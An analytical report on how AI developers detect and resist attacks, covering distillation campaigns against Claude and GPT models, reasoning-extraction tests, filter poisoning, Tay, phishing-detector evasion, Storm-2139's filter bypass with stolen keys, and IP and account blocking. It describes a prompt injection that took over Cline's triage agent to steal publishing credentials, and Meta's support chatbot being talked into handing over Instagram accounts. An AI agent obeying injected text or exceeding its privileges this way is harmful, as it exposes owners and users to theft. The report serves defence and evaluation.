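According to the agencies, the copiers send requests to US developers directly and through cloud providers, services that bundle many companies' models, and proxy networks. If a developer blocks one route, the copiers' software automatically switches to another, so a ban can work as intended yet barely interrupt the copying. Other companies run several of these routes, and the model's developer may see only the intermediary's details, not those of the person who sent the request.

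Anthropic reports that proxy services also use keys stolen from legitimate companies. Revoking a stolen key blocks the copier but cuts off the owner's software until the owner installs a new key. A responder who mistakes the owner for the attacker might close the whole account.

The agencies recommend three measures:

1. Developers should detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to what the customer pays.
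2. They should subtly change the answers to suspected copiers, to make the copied data less valuable.
3. They should share information with other model developers, cloud providers and resellers, so that they can recognise a campaign spread over several services.

Changing the answers is the most doubtful of these countermeasures. The agencies report that the copiers have sophisticated ways to check answers for signs of tampering, so a change must be subtle enough to pass the check but large enough to spoil the data. Honest customers wrongly flagged as copiers would probably not notice the change either. Anthropic had already withdrawn a hidden safeguard in June after researchers objected to that risk. In February, Anthropic said it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for copying without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

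The campaigns better support the case for sharing information. In one of them, Zhipu collected answers from another US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic would see a lot of grading in its own records and the other company would see a lot of question answering, but combining the records reveals what the work was for. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and the government. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes a partnership between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against copying.

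### The reported success of automated defences

The strongest evidence for automation came on 12 October 2026, when Anthropic announced that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as early evidence. The effect would be much larger than any the companies had reported from bans.

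*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. This figure covers only hidden reasoning. A model can also be trained on ordinary answers, and copiers who ask only for those may have lost much less.

Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the count would fall if copiers stopped or if some of them evaded detection. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that no independent audit has confirmed the result, and that Anthropic acknowledges it has not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences.

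Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for the filter that detects extraction attempts. Such a rate would still produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare, but copying campaigns send many requests. Suppose a service receives 1 billion requests a day, 3 million of them from a campaign like Alibaba's at its peak. These figures and those that follow are invented, except for the size of the campaign. A filter that detects 90% of hostile requests, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would block 2.7 million hostile requests and about 1 million legitimate ones a day. Almost three quarters of the alarms would be real, but after the campaign moved elsewhere, nearly all of them would be false.

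Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests that it blocks before Claude answers, according to KultureGeek. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, and it would have raised the price of a search like the one with 12,000 test requests. But honest customers may also be charged when their requests are blocked by mistake.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the system's responses and tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI used six different attacking models. In a second test,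 where the attackers wanted the reasoning behind the current answer, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

At the average success rate of 0.2%, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each piece of reasoning, up from about two before. Even 151 million attempts, as many as Alibaba's exchanges with Claude, would then produce only about 300,000 pieces. But an average of 0.2% could mean either that every technique works once in 500 attempts or that one technique in 500 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that technique can use it until OpenAI notices, so the success rate of the best technique would be more informative than the average.

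It is also uncertain how much a copier loses without the hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the exact reasoning and one on the summaries that customers see. According to OKDiario, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing allowed in the test, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous cybersecurity skills, but its results also show that a competitor with only the visible text can learn a good deal.

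### Filters, design changes and investigators

Both companies combined several kinds of defence.

| Kind of defence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | A two-stage filter for extraction attempts | Filters on requests, on answers and on data passed to other software |
| Changes to the model or service | Summaries in place of full reasoning; limits on how stored reasoning can be reused | Training the model to refuse extraction; limits on how stored reasoning can be reused |
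| Investigations and action against accounts | Bans on tens of thousands of accounts; identity checks; usage caps | Action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week; bans on whole networks |

Anthropic measured its 90 to 99% reduction on real traffic while all of its defences were in use. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists controls on the movement of reasoning, the two-stage filter, and bans, caps and charges, but neither it nor the other press accounts give each defence's share of the reduction. The filter may have contributed little because the design changes had already stopped most copiers, or the other way round. Anthropic could estimate these shares from its records, for example by comparing new accounts, to which some of the restrictions applied first, with older ones.

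OpenAI's test is better evidence of what automated defence can do alone, because it apparently involved only attacking programs and safeguards, with no investigators banning accounts. But GPT-6.2 Astra differs from GPT-6 Astra in its training, its filters and the way the service handles reasoning. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% reflects all three changes, so the test does not show how much the filters contributed. It also leaves out attackers' other options, such as buying stored conversations.

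Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI was still acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, and that the pace increased significantly over the summer. OpenAI published these figures only three days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so nearly all of the bans came before the release and don't show whether the new safeguards reduced the work. Figures for the following months would show whether better safeguards lead attackers to give up their accounts or to open more.

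The investigators' contribution is the hardest part to measure. They linked accounts through payments, timing and metadata, identified the organisation probably responsible, and shared signs of the campaigns with other companies. Success rates for extraction do not measure this work. Some of the automated defences also depend on earlier work by people. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack its filters, then fixed the weaknesses they found, and OpenAI confirmed weaknesses that outside researchers had reported.

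The companies do not make clear how many of the account bans a person decided on. Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins, according to KultureGeek. There were tens of thousands of bans, so it seems unlikely that a person examined each account. More probably, an investigator decides that a network is hostile, and a program then bans every account that matches it. If so, one mistake about a network could affect thousands of customers. The false positive rate of a filter for individual requests does not measure how often such mistakes happen.

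### Disputed attribution and the companies' interests

Several claims in these reports are easy to confuse. The reporting companies have direct records of somebody sending millions of suspicious requests. They infer from metadata, payments and timing that a particular company was responsible. They also claim that the answers were used to train a particular model, and that this explains much of the model's quality. Each of these claims needs additional evidence, most of which the reporting companies have not published.

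Moonshot denied in July that it had created its model Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. By September, OpenAI had attributed a core cluster of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to a single group. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its own attributions. Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on Anthropic's October claims.

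Proxy networks make attribution harder for anyone without access to the records. When several companies and unrelated customers use the same accounts, a shared address or payment card can identify the reseller but not the buyer. Anthropic's more specific evidence, such as metadata that matched named employees, would be much more convincing, but outsiders cannot examine it.

The government advisory strengthens the evidence for these campaigns, though it contains at least one error. The agencies state that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. By their own account, R1 came out in early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error does not disprove the campaigns, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory's details as independently verified.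 The agencies also say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying, a claim that Anthropic did not make in its February account.

The companies have an interest in how the public sees these campaigns. Reports of large campaigns strengthen the argument for government action, and reports of large reductions in copying reassure customers and investors. In its February post, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both pressed the US government to act, and that officials threatened sanctions against Chinese companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a bill to identify, punish and deter such copying passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously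 in April.

Some of the companies' disclosures went against their own interests. Anthropic admitted that Alibaba had moved to new accounts after a ban, and says it has turned away significant revenue by refusing this traffic. It is unlikely to have invented a problem that led it to turn away paying customers. But this is stronger evidence for the existence of the campaigns than for the exact counts or the claims about what competitors built with the data.

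The law does not clearly treat copying as theft. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, considers trade secret claims very unlikely to succeed against distillation as the companies describe it. Copying often violates a service's terms, but LawAI warns that calling every such violation theft would leave no limit on what counts as theft. Using false identities or otherwise getting around access restrictions is more serious legally and could support civil or criminal claims. The records that investigators use to link accounts may therefore be more useful in court than proof that a competitor trained on the model's answers. Anthropic's two accounts of the campaigns mention bans and identity checks but no court order.

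All the published cases are ones that a company noticed. A copier who paid with genuine cards, sent varied requests at an ordinary rate and never asked for hidden reasoning might not appear in any of the totals. An outside tester could measure part of this gap by running a copying campaign of known size, with the agreement of a company's management but without warning its investigators. The test would provide a detection rate, which the existing reports cannot, by recording what share of the tester's accounts the company found and how much data they had collected by then.

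## Case reports of single attacks

A copying campaign sends enough requests over several weeks to give investigators plenty of data to compare. Many other attacks are shorter or leave fewer traces, so the evidence on them comes from reports of individual attacks. Some of these reports omit who noticed the attack or what stopped it.

### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Bursztein says that some of the most advanced spammer groups send false "not spam" reports like those Gmail received in 2017 and 2018, and that Google sees such attempts regularly. The case is good evidence that attackers try to poison filters in use. Google evidently recognised the four large attempts as malicious, at least in hindsight, but Bursztein doesn't say whether a person or a program noticed them, whether the filter got worse, or what ended them.

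He does recommend limiting the share of training data that a small group of accounts or addresses can supply, a safeguard that works even if nobody recognises the attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that spammers send a million false reports from 1,000 accounts, and the developer uses at most ten reports from each account. Only 10,000 of the reports, or 1%, then affect the filter. To get all million reports past the limit, the spammers would need 100,000 accounts, 100 times as many.

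Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system and other checks. False reports that weakened one of these would not necessarily get spam past the rest.

### Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenage American girl and was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. A company spokesperson, quoted by Spokane Public Radio (2016), said Microsoft had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay. The problem was easy to notice because anyone on Twitter could read the posts.

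Tay lacked an effective automated check on what it posted. Spokane Public Radio and Fortune (2016) reported that it apparently had no filter for particular words, such as racist insults. It did have prepared answers for some sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. The developers had therefore expected some trouble but underestimated it.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft shut it down, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to approve one by one. Microsoft deleted offensive tweets, but that didn't prevent new ones. The shutdown stopped them immediately but also ended the service for everyone.

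It is not publicly known how much of the abuse involved learning. Many of the worst tweets were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat. A word filter could have caught many of these, and they would not have made retraining necessary. Other tweets were not repetitions. For example, when somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. If Tay had learned such answers from users, banning those users would not have removed the answers, as with the false reports to Gmail. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

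A week later, the people responding to the attack at Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. It got stuck telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest, and these tweets reached more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft shut it down again.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studies the phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The detector combines several image classifiers, which identify company logos, compare the page with the genuine website and look for login forms. If the combined score is clear, the system blocks or allows the page automatically. Uncertain cases go to security analysts, and the developers use these cases to improve the detector.

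The researchers looked at pages from July 2022 that concerned the 40 websites phishers imitated most. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174, or roughly 300 a day. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these and stopped after finding 100 possible adversarial examples.

The attackers' methods were simple. They had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They had left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that someone had used a model to calculate the changes, because one can't tell from a finished page how it was designed. They considered it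 unlikely, since the simple tricks worked.

These pages only partly evaded the detector, which could not identify them as phishing but sent them to an analyst because its result was uncertain. Uncertainty was a poor sign of evasion, since nearly all of the pages the researchers examined were unusual for other reasons, such as a new company logo. But the analysts only had to decide whether each page was phishing, not work out why the result was uncertain. The researchers studied the pages rather than the analysts' decisions, so the case doesn't show how often the analysts were right.

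Phishers also got little feedback from this system. To learn how it classified their page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. Participants in a 2021 competition got much more feedback, because they could submit altered phishing pages to seven detectors and see each one's score immediately. Four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven detectors, using between 320 and 9,982 queries.

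The number of queries was a poor measure of effort. The winners, a team of two, used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. Someone working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries, about 50 a day. The simulated attackers in laboratory tests often sent thousands of queries without a break, which is much easier for a stateful detector to notice.

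### Stolen keys to Microsoft's image generator

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole keys from several customers and used them to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

The service's automated filters checked both the prompt and the result, and another program could rewrite a prompt to make it safer. A monitoring system looked for repeated harmful use, and employees could review what it flagged. Microsoft alleges that the group's software tried to prevent the rewriting and reported which prompts the filters had rejected, helping the group work out how to get around the filters. If so, the group studied its failed requests, much as the lab did when it sent 12,000 test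 requests to Claude.

The keys were valid, so the service accepted the group's requests as coming from paying customers. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate forbidden images. An investigation then established that the keys were stolen. The complaint doesn't specify whether a filter, an employee or a customer first noticed the misuse.

That fact could not have come from the images alone, and it changed the right response. Microsoft usually emails the customer about the abuse, gives them a chance to explain, and suspends their access if it continues. Here the customers were victims, so suspending them would have penalized the wrong party.

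According to Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Microsoft revoked the group's access and added further safeguards when it discovered the abuse. But the group had apparently stolen keys systematically and could look for more. In December 2024, about five months after the discovery, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people. A court order allowed it to seize a website the group depended on, which interrupted the operation and gave investigators more evidence.

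The lawsuit also produced information that Microsoft could not have found in its own logs. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members of the network discussed the case on channels the company was monitoring and guessed who the unnamed defendants were. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and one email described a proxy service with more than 3,500 users. Some members published the lawyers' names and personal details. By 27 February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

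Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and was a powerful deterrent. The emails suggest that at least some members were frightened, but the company published no count of stolen keys or harmful images from before and after the seizure. Microsoft also alleges that some defendants had adapted their proxy software to other companies' models. Some users may therefore have switched to another service, as the copiers of language models did after bans.

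### A tampered release of the coding assistant Cline

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI programming assistant. The project had used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users submitted on GitHub, a website where developers share code. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account could use prompt injection to take control of this agent between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026. The agent had broad privileges, so an attacker could then steal the credentials that Cline's developers used to publish new versions.

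Khan, a security researcher, tried to warn the developers privately. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, they ignored his last email on 7 February. He published his findings two days later, and the developers fixed the flaw within about 30 minutes. In an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's project.

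Removing the flawed agent didn't cancel any publishing code that an attacker had already stolen. *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the stolen code to the agent and reports that the developers had not revoked it. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, eight days after the fix, an attacker used it to publish a new version of Cline on npm, a public site from which developers install software.

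Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, reports that the tampered version differed from the previous release only by an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, classifies the package as malicious but describes OpenClaw as harmless. The important fact was that Cline's developers had not authorised the release. A malware detector that examined only the files would have had little to find.

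By 11:23 a.m., the developers had published a clean version and revoked the stolen code. The tampered version had been available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developers also stopped relying on a permanent code, which someone could steal, to publish new versions. GitHub's build system now proves its identity to npm when it publishes a version.

An earlier sign of trouble had appeared in GitHub's public records. On 31 January, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an account named "glthub-actions" opened and closed several test reports on Cline's project. The name differs by one letter from that of GitHub's own automation service. A person or a simple program could have noticed the imitation, but only by checking who had submitted the reports.

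### Where the deciding clue came from

The five cases differ in how useful the model's own signals were.

| Case | What the attacker changed | Alarm that failed or was missing | Deciding clue | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Reports used for training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tay | Messages sent to the chatbot | No effective check on its posts | Offensive public posts | Shutdown by Microsoft |
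| Phishing detector | Names, logos and layout of pages | Classifiers gave no clear verdict | The detector's own uncertainty | Review by analysts, if they judged correctly |
| Storm-2139 | Prompts and the software that sent them | Filters let harmful requests through | Theft of customers' keys | Revoked access and a court-ordered seizure |
| Cline | Text that the agent read | Developers ignored a private warning | Release that nobody had authorised | Clean version and a revoked publishing code |

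The phishing case was the only one in which the model's output led people to the attack before the harm was done. Tay's output also pointed to the attack, but people had to judge it after it was published. Responders needed to know who owned a key in the Storm-2139 case, and who had permission to publish in the Cline case.

In a similar attack at the end of May 2026, attackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to add their email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts, which let them reset the passwords. There were very public clues to the attack. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions spread on the messaging service Telegram and that attackers defaced the Obama White House account, among others. Meta said on the Monday that it had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot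 to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Meta notified the state of Maine that 20,225 Instagram accounts were likely taken over, according to *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot* (Roth, 2026). The attack worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Two-factor authentication, an ordinary login protection, therefore blocked an attack that the chatbot failed to stop, without anyone having to intervene.

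Software can sometimes interpret information from outside the model without a person's help. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam defence checks an action in four stages. It first looks for signs that a program rather than a person is acting, then checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether its activity looks normal. Only the last stage examines the content. The system can respond with a ban or a CAPTCHA, remove the content, or wait, and blocked spammers usually can't tell which stage caught them. Much of this is automatic. A company could also automate a check for account names that imitate GitHub's services, but a person would first have to think of it.

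Human responders contributed most when the facts they needed were scattered or the response required authority. Microsoft had to connect forbidden images with stolen keys and then persuade a judge. In Cline's case, by contrast, a person had found and reported the weakness, but other people caused the delay.

### Attacks missing from the case reports

Case reports probably exaggerate how often people stop attacks. Suppose a company faces 1,000 attacks in a year. Programs stop 950, people stop 40, and nobody notices the other 10. Nobody writes up the 950 because they are routine, and nobody can write up the 10. All the reports then describe attacks that people stopped, so a reader might conclude that people stop every attack. The reports also don't show how many attacks went unnoticed, since they would be the same whether the number was 10 or 500.

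Bursztein describes a rare published example of successful automation, although it did not involve an attack on a model. When the price of bitcoin rose in late 2017, many people used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine it on computers that Google rents out. Google already had a program that looked for unusual behaviour on these machines. Mining changed their use of resources so sharply that the program detected it, and Google could limit the abuse and warn the owners of hijacked machines.

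Public incident databases do not reliably show how common attacks on machine learning systems are. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks may have been rare, or victims may have missed them or described them in other words. For example, someone could easily record the attack on Cline as an ordinary case of stolen credentials.

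The organisations involved also choose what to publish. Microsoft wrote about Storm-2139 while it was suing the group, and had reason to emphasise the harm and the success of its response. Google had reason not to tell spammers how it had recognised their false reports. These motives affect which details the accounts leave out, but don't make the accounts false.

A company could estimate how many attacks go unnoticed by having people check a random sample of what its detector confidently allowed. The phishing study covered only pages the detector was unsure about. If analysts checked 1,000 randomly chosen pages that the detector had allowed and found no phishing, they could be about 95% confident that less than 0.3% of all allowed pages were phishing. If the detector allowed 300,000 pages a month, up to 900 of them could still be phishing.

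## Measurements of blocking by IP address and account

Microsoft and Cline's developers both responded to attacks by cutting off access, which they could do without understanding how the model had been misused. An IP block likewise applies regardless of what the sender asks the model to do. Researchers have measured how many bystanders share an IP address and how many addresses attackers can use. Nearly all of these measurements concern internet traffic in general rather than attacks on models.

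### How an IP block works

Every request carries the IP address it came from, which the service needs in order to reply. A blocking rule drops the request if this address is on a list. The rule can run in a router or firewall at the edge of the company's network, in the software that runs the model, or at a content delivery network (CDN), a company that handles requests for many websites. A rule at the edge acts before the model does any work but can usually check little more than the address, while a rule in the software can also check the account, the key and the text of the request. Network equipment can check addresses as fast as traffic arrives, so *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection* (Ramanathan, 2020) describes blocklists as a possible emergency response to a new or very large attack.

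A rule can cover a single address, a range, or a whole network. IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and administrators often treat 256 neighbouring ones as a unit. In IPv6, the newer version, addresses are so plentiful that providers give each subscriber a range, as Strowes explains on RIPE Labs. A common size, written "/64", contains about 18 billion billion addresses, so a subscriber could easily evade a block on one address. *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior* (Li and Freeman, 2020) nevertheless found that blocking either single IPv6 addresses or /64 ranges gave a better trade-off than blocking IPv4 addresses, perhaps because few abusers bothered to change address within their range.

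The length of a block matters because IP addresses are reassigned. On some home networks, a subscriber gets a new address every day, so a block is useful for about a day and then affects somebody else. An attacker can sometimes also change address on purpose by giving up the current one and requesting another, according to a draft on IPv6 addressing from the IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards.

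A block can stop an attack that needs continued access. Suppose an evasion attack on an image model takes 1,000 queries and the defender blocks the sender after 200. The other 800 get no answer, even if the defender doesn't know what the attacker was changing in the images. But the attacker keeps the first 200 answers and can continue from another address, so the block ends the attack only if new addresses are hard to get. The same applies to copying a model with innocent-looking queries, as long as something other than the queries has exposed the copier.

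### Bystanders behind shared addresses

Because IPv4 addresses have run out, many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. This is called carrier-grade network address translation, or carrier-grade NAT, and the customers usually don't know about it. If one of them attacks a model and the company running the model blocks the address, all of them lose access.

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, used the records of a large CDN to measure how common it is for many subscribers to share an address. They counted an address as "massively shared" if its traffic followed a smooth daily curve, because one household's traffic varies irregularly from hour to hour but the combined traffic of many households does not. It took the combined traffic of between 45 and 160 single subscribers to produce such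 a curve. On networks with one subscriber per address, only about 2% of addresses met the test.

In July 2025, 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared, but they sent 41% of IPv4 requests. Their share of requests rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. If attackers connect from the same places as everyone else, about four in ten hostile IPv4 requests come from an address with many innocent users, even though an administrator who blocked addresses at random would rarely block such an address.

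Blocking by IP address burdens some regions more than others. Massively shared addresses accounted for 29% of IPv4 requests from Europe and 97% of those from Somalia. Blocks on IPv6 addresses usually affect fewer people because sharing is much rarer there, with shared addresses accounting for under 6% of requests. But one large US provider sent 47% of its IPv6 traffic from massively shared ranges.

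Sharing an address already affects how websites treat people. Cloudflare, which runs another large CDN, lets its customers limit the number of requests they accept from an address. In 2025, Giotsas and Fayed reported in *One IP address, many users* that these limits were applied to carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as to others. Yet on average 7% of requests from the NAT addresses appeared to come from bots, compared with 13.1% elsewhere. A limit that is generous for a household can be far too low for a shared address. For example, 200 people who each send six requests an hour send 1,200 in total, which exceeds an hourly limit of 1,000. Because the comparison counts addresses, and many people share each NAT address, the difference in the number of people affected must be much larger.

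Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for shared addresses on 151 public blocklists. Their program contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and recorded when several answered from one address at the same time. It found 29,700 such addresses among the 2.2 million on the lists. Another 22,700 were in ranges where addresses were reassigned daily. Together these make up only about 2% of the listed addresses, but the method misses any shared address with fewer than two BitTorrent users.

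A listing could affect up to 78 people for up to 44 days. Some listings may have lasted longer, because the longer of the two observation periods was also 44 days. The number of people who lost access depends on which network operators used the lists. According to APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), the same researchers surveyed 65 operators and found that 70% typically used a list they had curated themselves. Outsiders cannot check those lists for shared addresses.

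### Residential proxy networks

Some proxy networks send their customers' traffic through phones, televisions and other devices in people's homes. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) describes how most commercial ones work. A customer's request goes through the proxy company's own network and then through a home device, so the website receives it from a household's IP address. The device may have come with the proxy software installed, or its owner may have downloaded an app that contained it. The paper also cites research showing that programs that collect data from websites increasingly use these services to get past bot defences.

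One such network, IPIDEA, advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, with 69,000 new ones each day, according to The Hacker News (2026). These are the seller's own figures and may be exaggerated. If they are right, a defender who blocked 10,000 of its addresses a day would block fewer than the network added. Spread evenly across that many addresses, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would come to only about 25 per address over three months, too few to stand out in a busy household's traffic.

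In January 2026, Google took legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices in the IPIDEA network and added automatic protections for Android users, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week that month, Google saw more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses. Their activities included breaking into companies' online software and trying common passwords on many accounts. The count doesn't show how many groups attacked machine learning models.

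In July, Google acted with the FBI and others against a second network, NetNut. Google estimated that NetNut had at least 2 million devices and believed the action had reduced the number available by millions. But Google (2026) also reports that proxy operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. Many well-known proxy brands were already selling access to NetNut's devices under their own names. An attacker whose supplier loses its devices may therefore notice little change.

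Google concluded that it would have to target several connected networks to have a lasting effect. Its July announcement contains no figures for hostile traffic before and after either action. The removals may have made proxies scarcer or more expensive, and a record of proxy prices over the year would help show whether they did.

### What a ban costs the attacker

The effect of a ban depends on how much it costs to replace what the attacker has lost. Suppose the attacker needs a new account after each ban, and every answer has the same value. Leaving aside query fees, the attack stops paying when:

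cost of a replacement × bans per answer > value of an answer

If the defender bans each account after 500 answers on average, the ban rate is 1 in 500. The figures in the table are invented and assume that each answer is worth 5 cents.

| Cost of a new account | Answers before a ban | Account cost per answer | Does the attack still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 500 | 1 cent | Yes |
| $5 | 50 | 10 cents | No |
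| $50 | 500 | 10 cents | No |
| 10 cents | 4 | 2.5 cents | Yes |

Banning accounts after a tenth as many answers raises an attacker's costs as much as making each account ten times as expensive. But when accounts cost almost nothing, even banning each one after four answers isn't enough to stop an attack.

Linking accounts also raises the ban rate. Suppose an attacker buys 1,000 accounts at $5 each, and the defender links and bans them all after each has supplied only 50 answers. The attacker has paid 10 cents per answer, even though no single account sent enough queries to look suspicious.

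The same calculation applies to IP addresses, except that a replacement is free if the attacker's proxy service charges for traffic rather than for each address. Blocking an address then delays the attacker only briefly, while the household that owns the device behind it may lose access for weeks.

The formula fails when a single answer is valuable enough. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon, or one adversarial image that gets a fraudulent payment through, may not mind losing the account afterwards. The formula also leaves out time. Someone copying a model with a product to release may give up because replacing accounts takes too long, even if each account is cheap.

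Much less is known about the real cost of fraudulent accounts than about that of IP addresses. The campaigns of 2026 showed that copiers could quickly move to accounts they already held, but not what those accounts had cost or how long the supply would last if a company kept banning whole pools of them.

Identity checks should make it harder to open many accounts, since an attacker needs a convincing identity for each one. An attacker can get around them with stolen keys, as Storm-2139 allegedly did, because the real customer has already passed the check. A reseller can also pass the check once and then serve many hidden customers. Anthropic's reported reduction in copying reflects all its defences together, so it doesn't show the effect of identity checks alone.

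Testing identity checks separately would be difficult. If a company checked a random half of new customers, attackers could keep signing up until they were assigned to the unchecked half. The company would learn more by introducing the checks in one country or for one product at a time, then measuring whether abuse fell there and whether it rose elsewhere.

### Addresses as evidence

Even when blocking an address is useless, a record of which accounts used it may help an investigator link them. For instance, the record might show several accounts switching from one set of addresses to another in the same minute. Abandoning those addresses doesn't remove them from the company's logs.

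A shared IP address is stronger evidence that two accounts are connected when fewer people use that address. Two accounts at one household's address are probably connected, but two behind the same carrier-grade NAT may belong to strangers in the same city. Large proxy pools can hide a connection. If one person runs two accounts and each uses 20 addresses picked at random from 6.1 million, the chance that the accounts share even one address is about 1 in 15,000. An investigator would do better to look for accounts that connect from 20 different homes in a day, or for addresses already known to belong to a proxy network. Honest people also travel and use proxies, so these signs need support from other evidence, such as payments or the timing of requests.

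Hsu and colleagues recommend that security systems move beyond attribution by IP address. This is sound advice for systems that treat each address as one person, but a less convincing reason to ignore addresses altogether, since Anthropic used them alongside other evidence to link accounts in the copying campaigns.

The two uses can conflict, since a block may prompt attackers to change the addresses and habits that connected their remaining accounts.

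### The case for conventional measures over robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should rely on measures outside the model. A robust model, one that attackers can't reliably fool, can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing to train. It also usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If a mistake costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, and training costs nothing extra, their model implies that robustness is worthwhile only when:

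loss of accuracy < accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

The adversarial training that Chen and colleagues tested reduced accuracy on ordinary images by almost 7 percentage points. By this rule, it would be worthwhile only if more than about 7% of images were attacks. If attacks made up 1 in 100,000 images, a mistake caused by an attacker would have to do about 8,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is possible for a bank that cannot recover fraudulent payments, but unlikely for an app that sorts photos.

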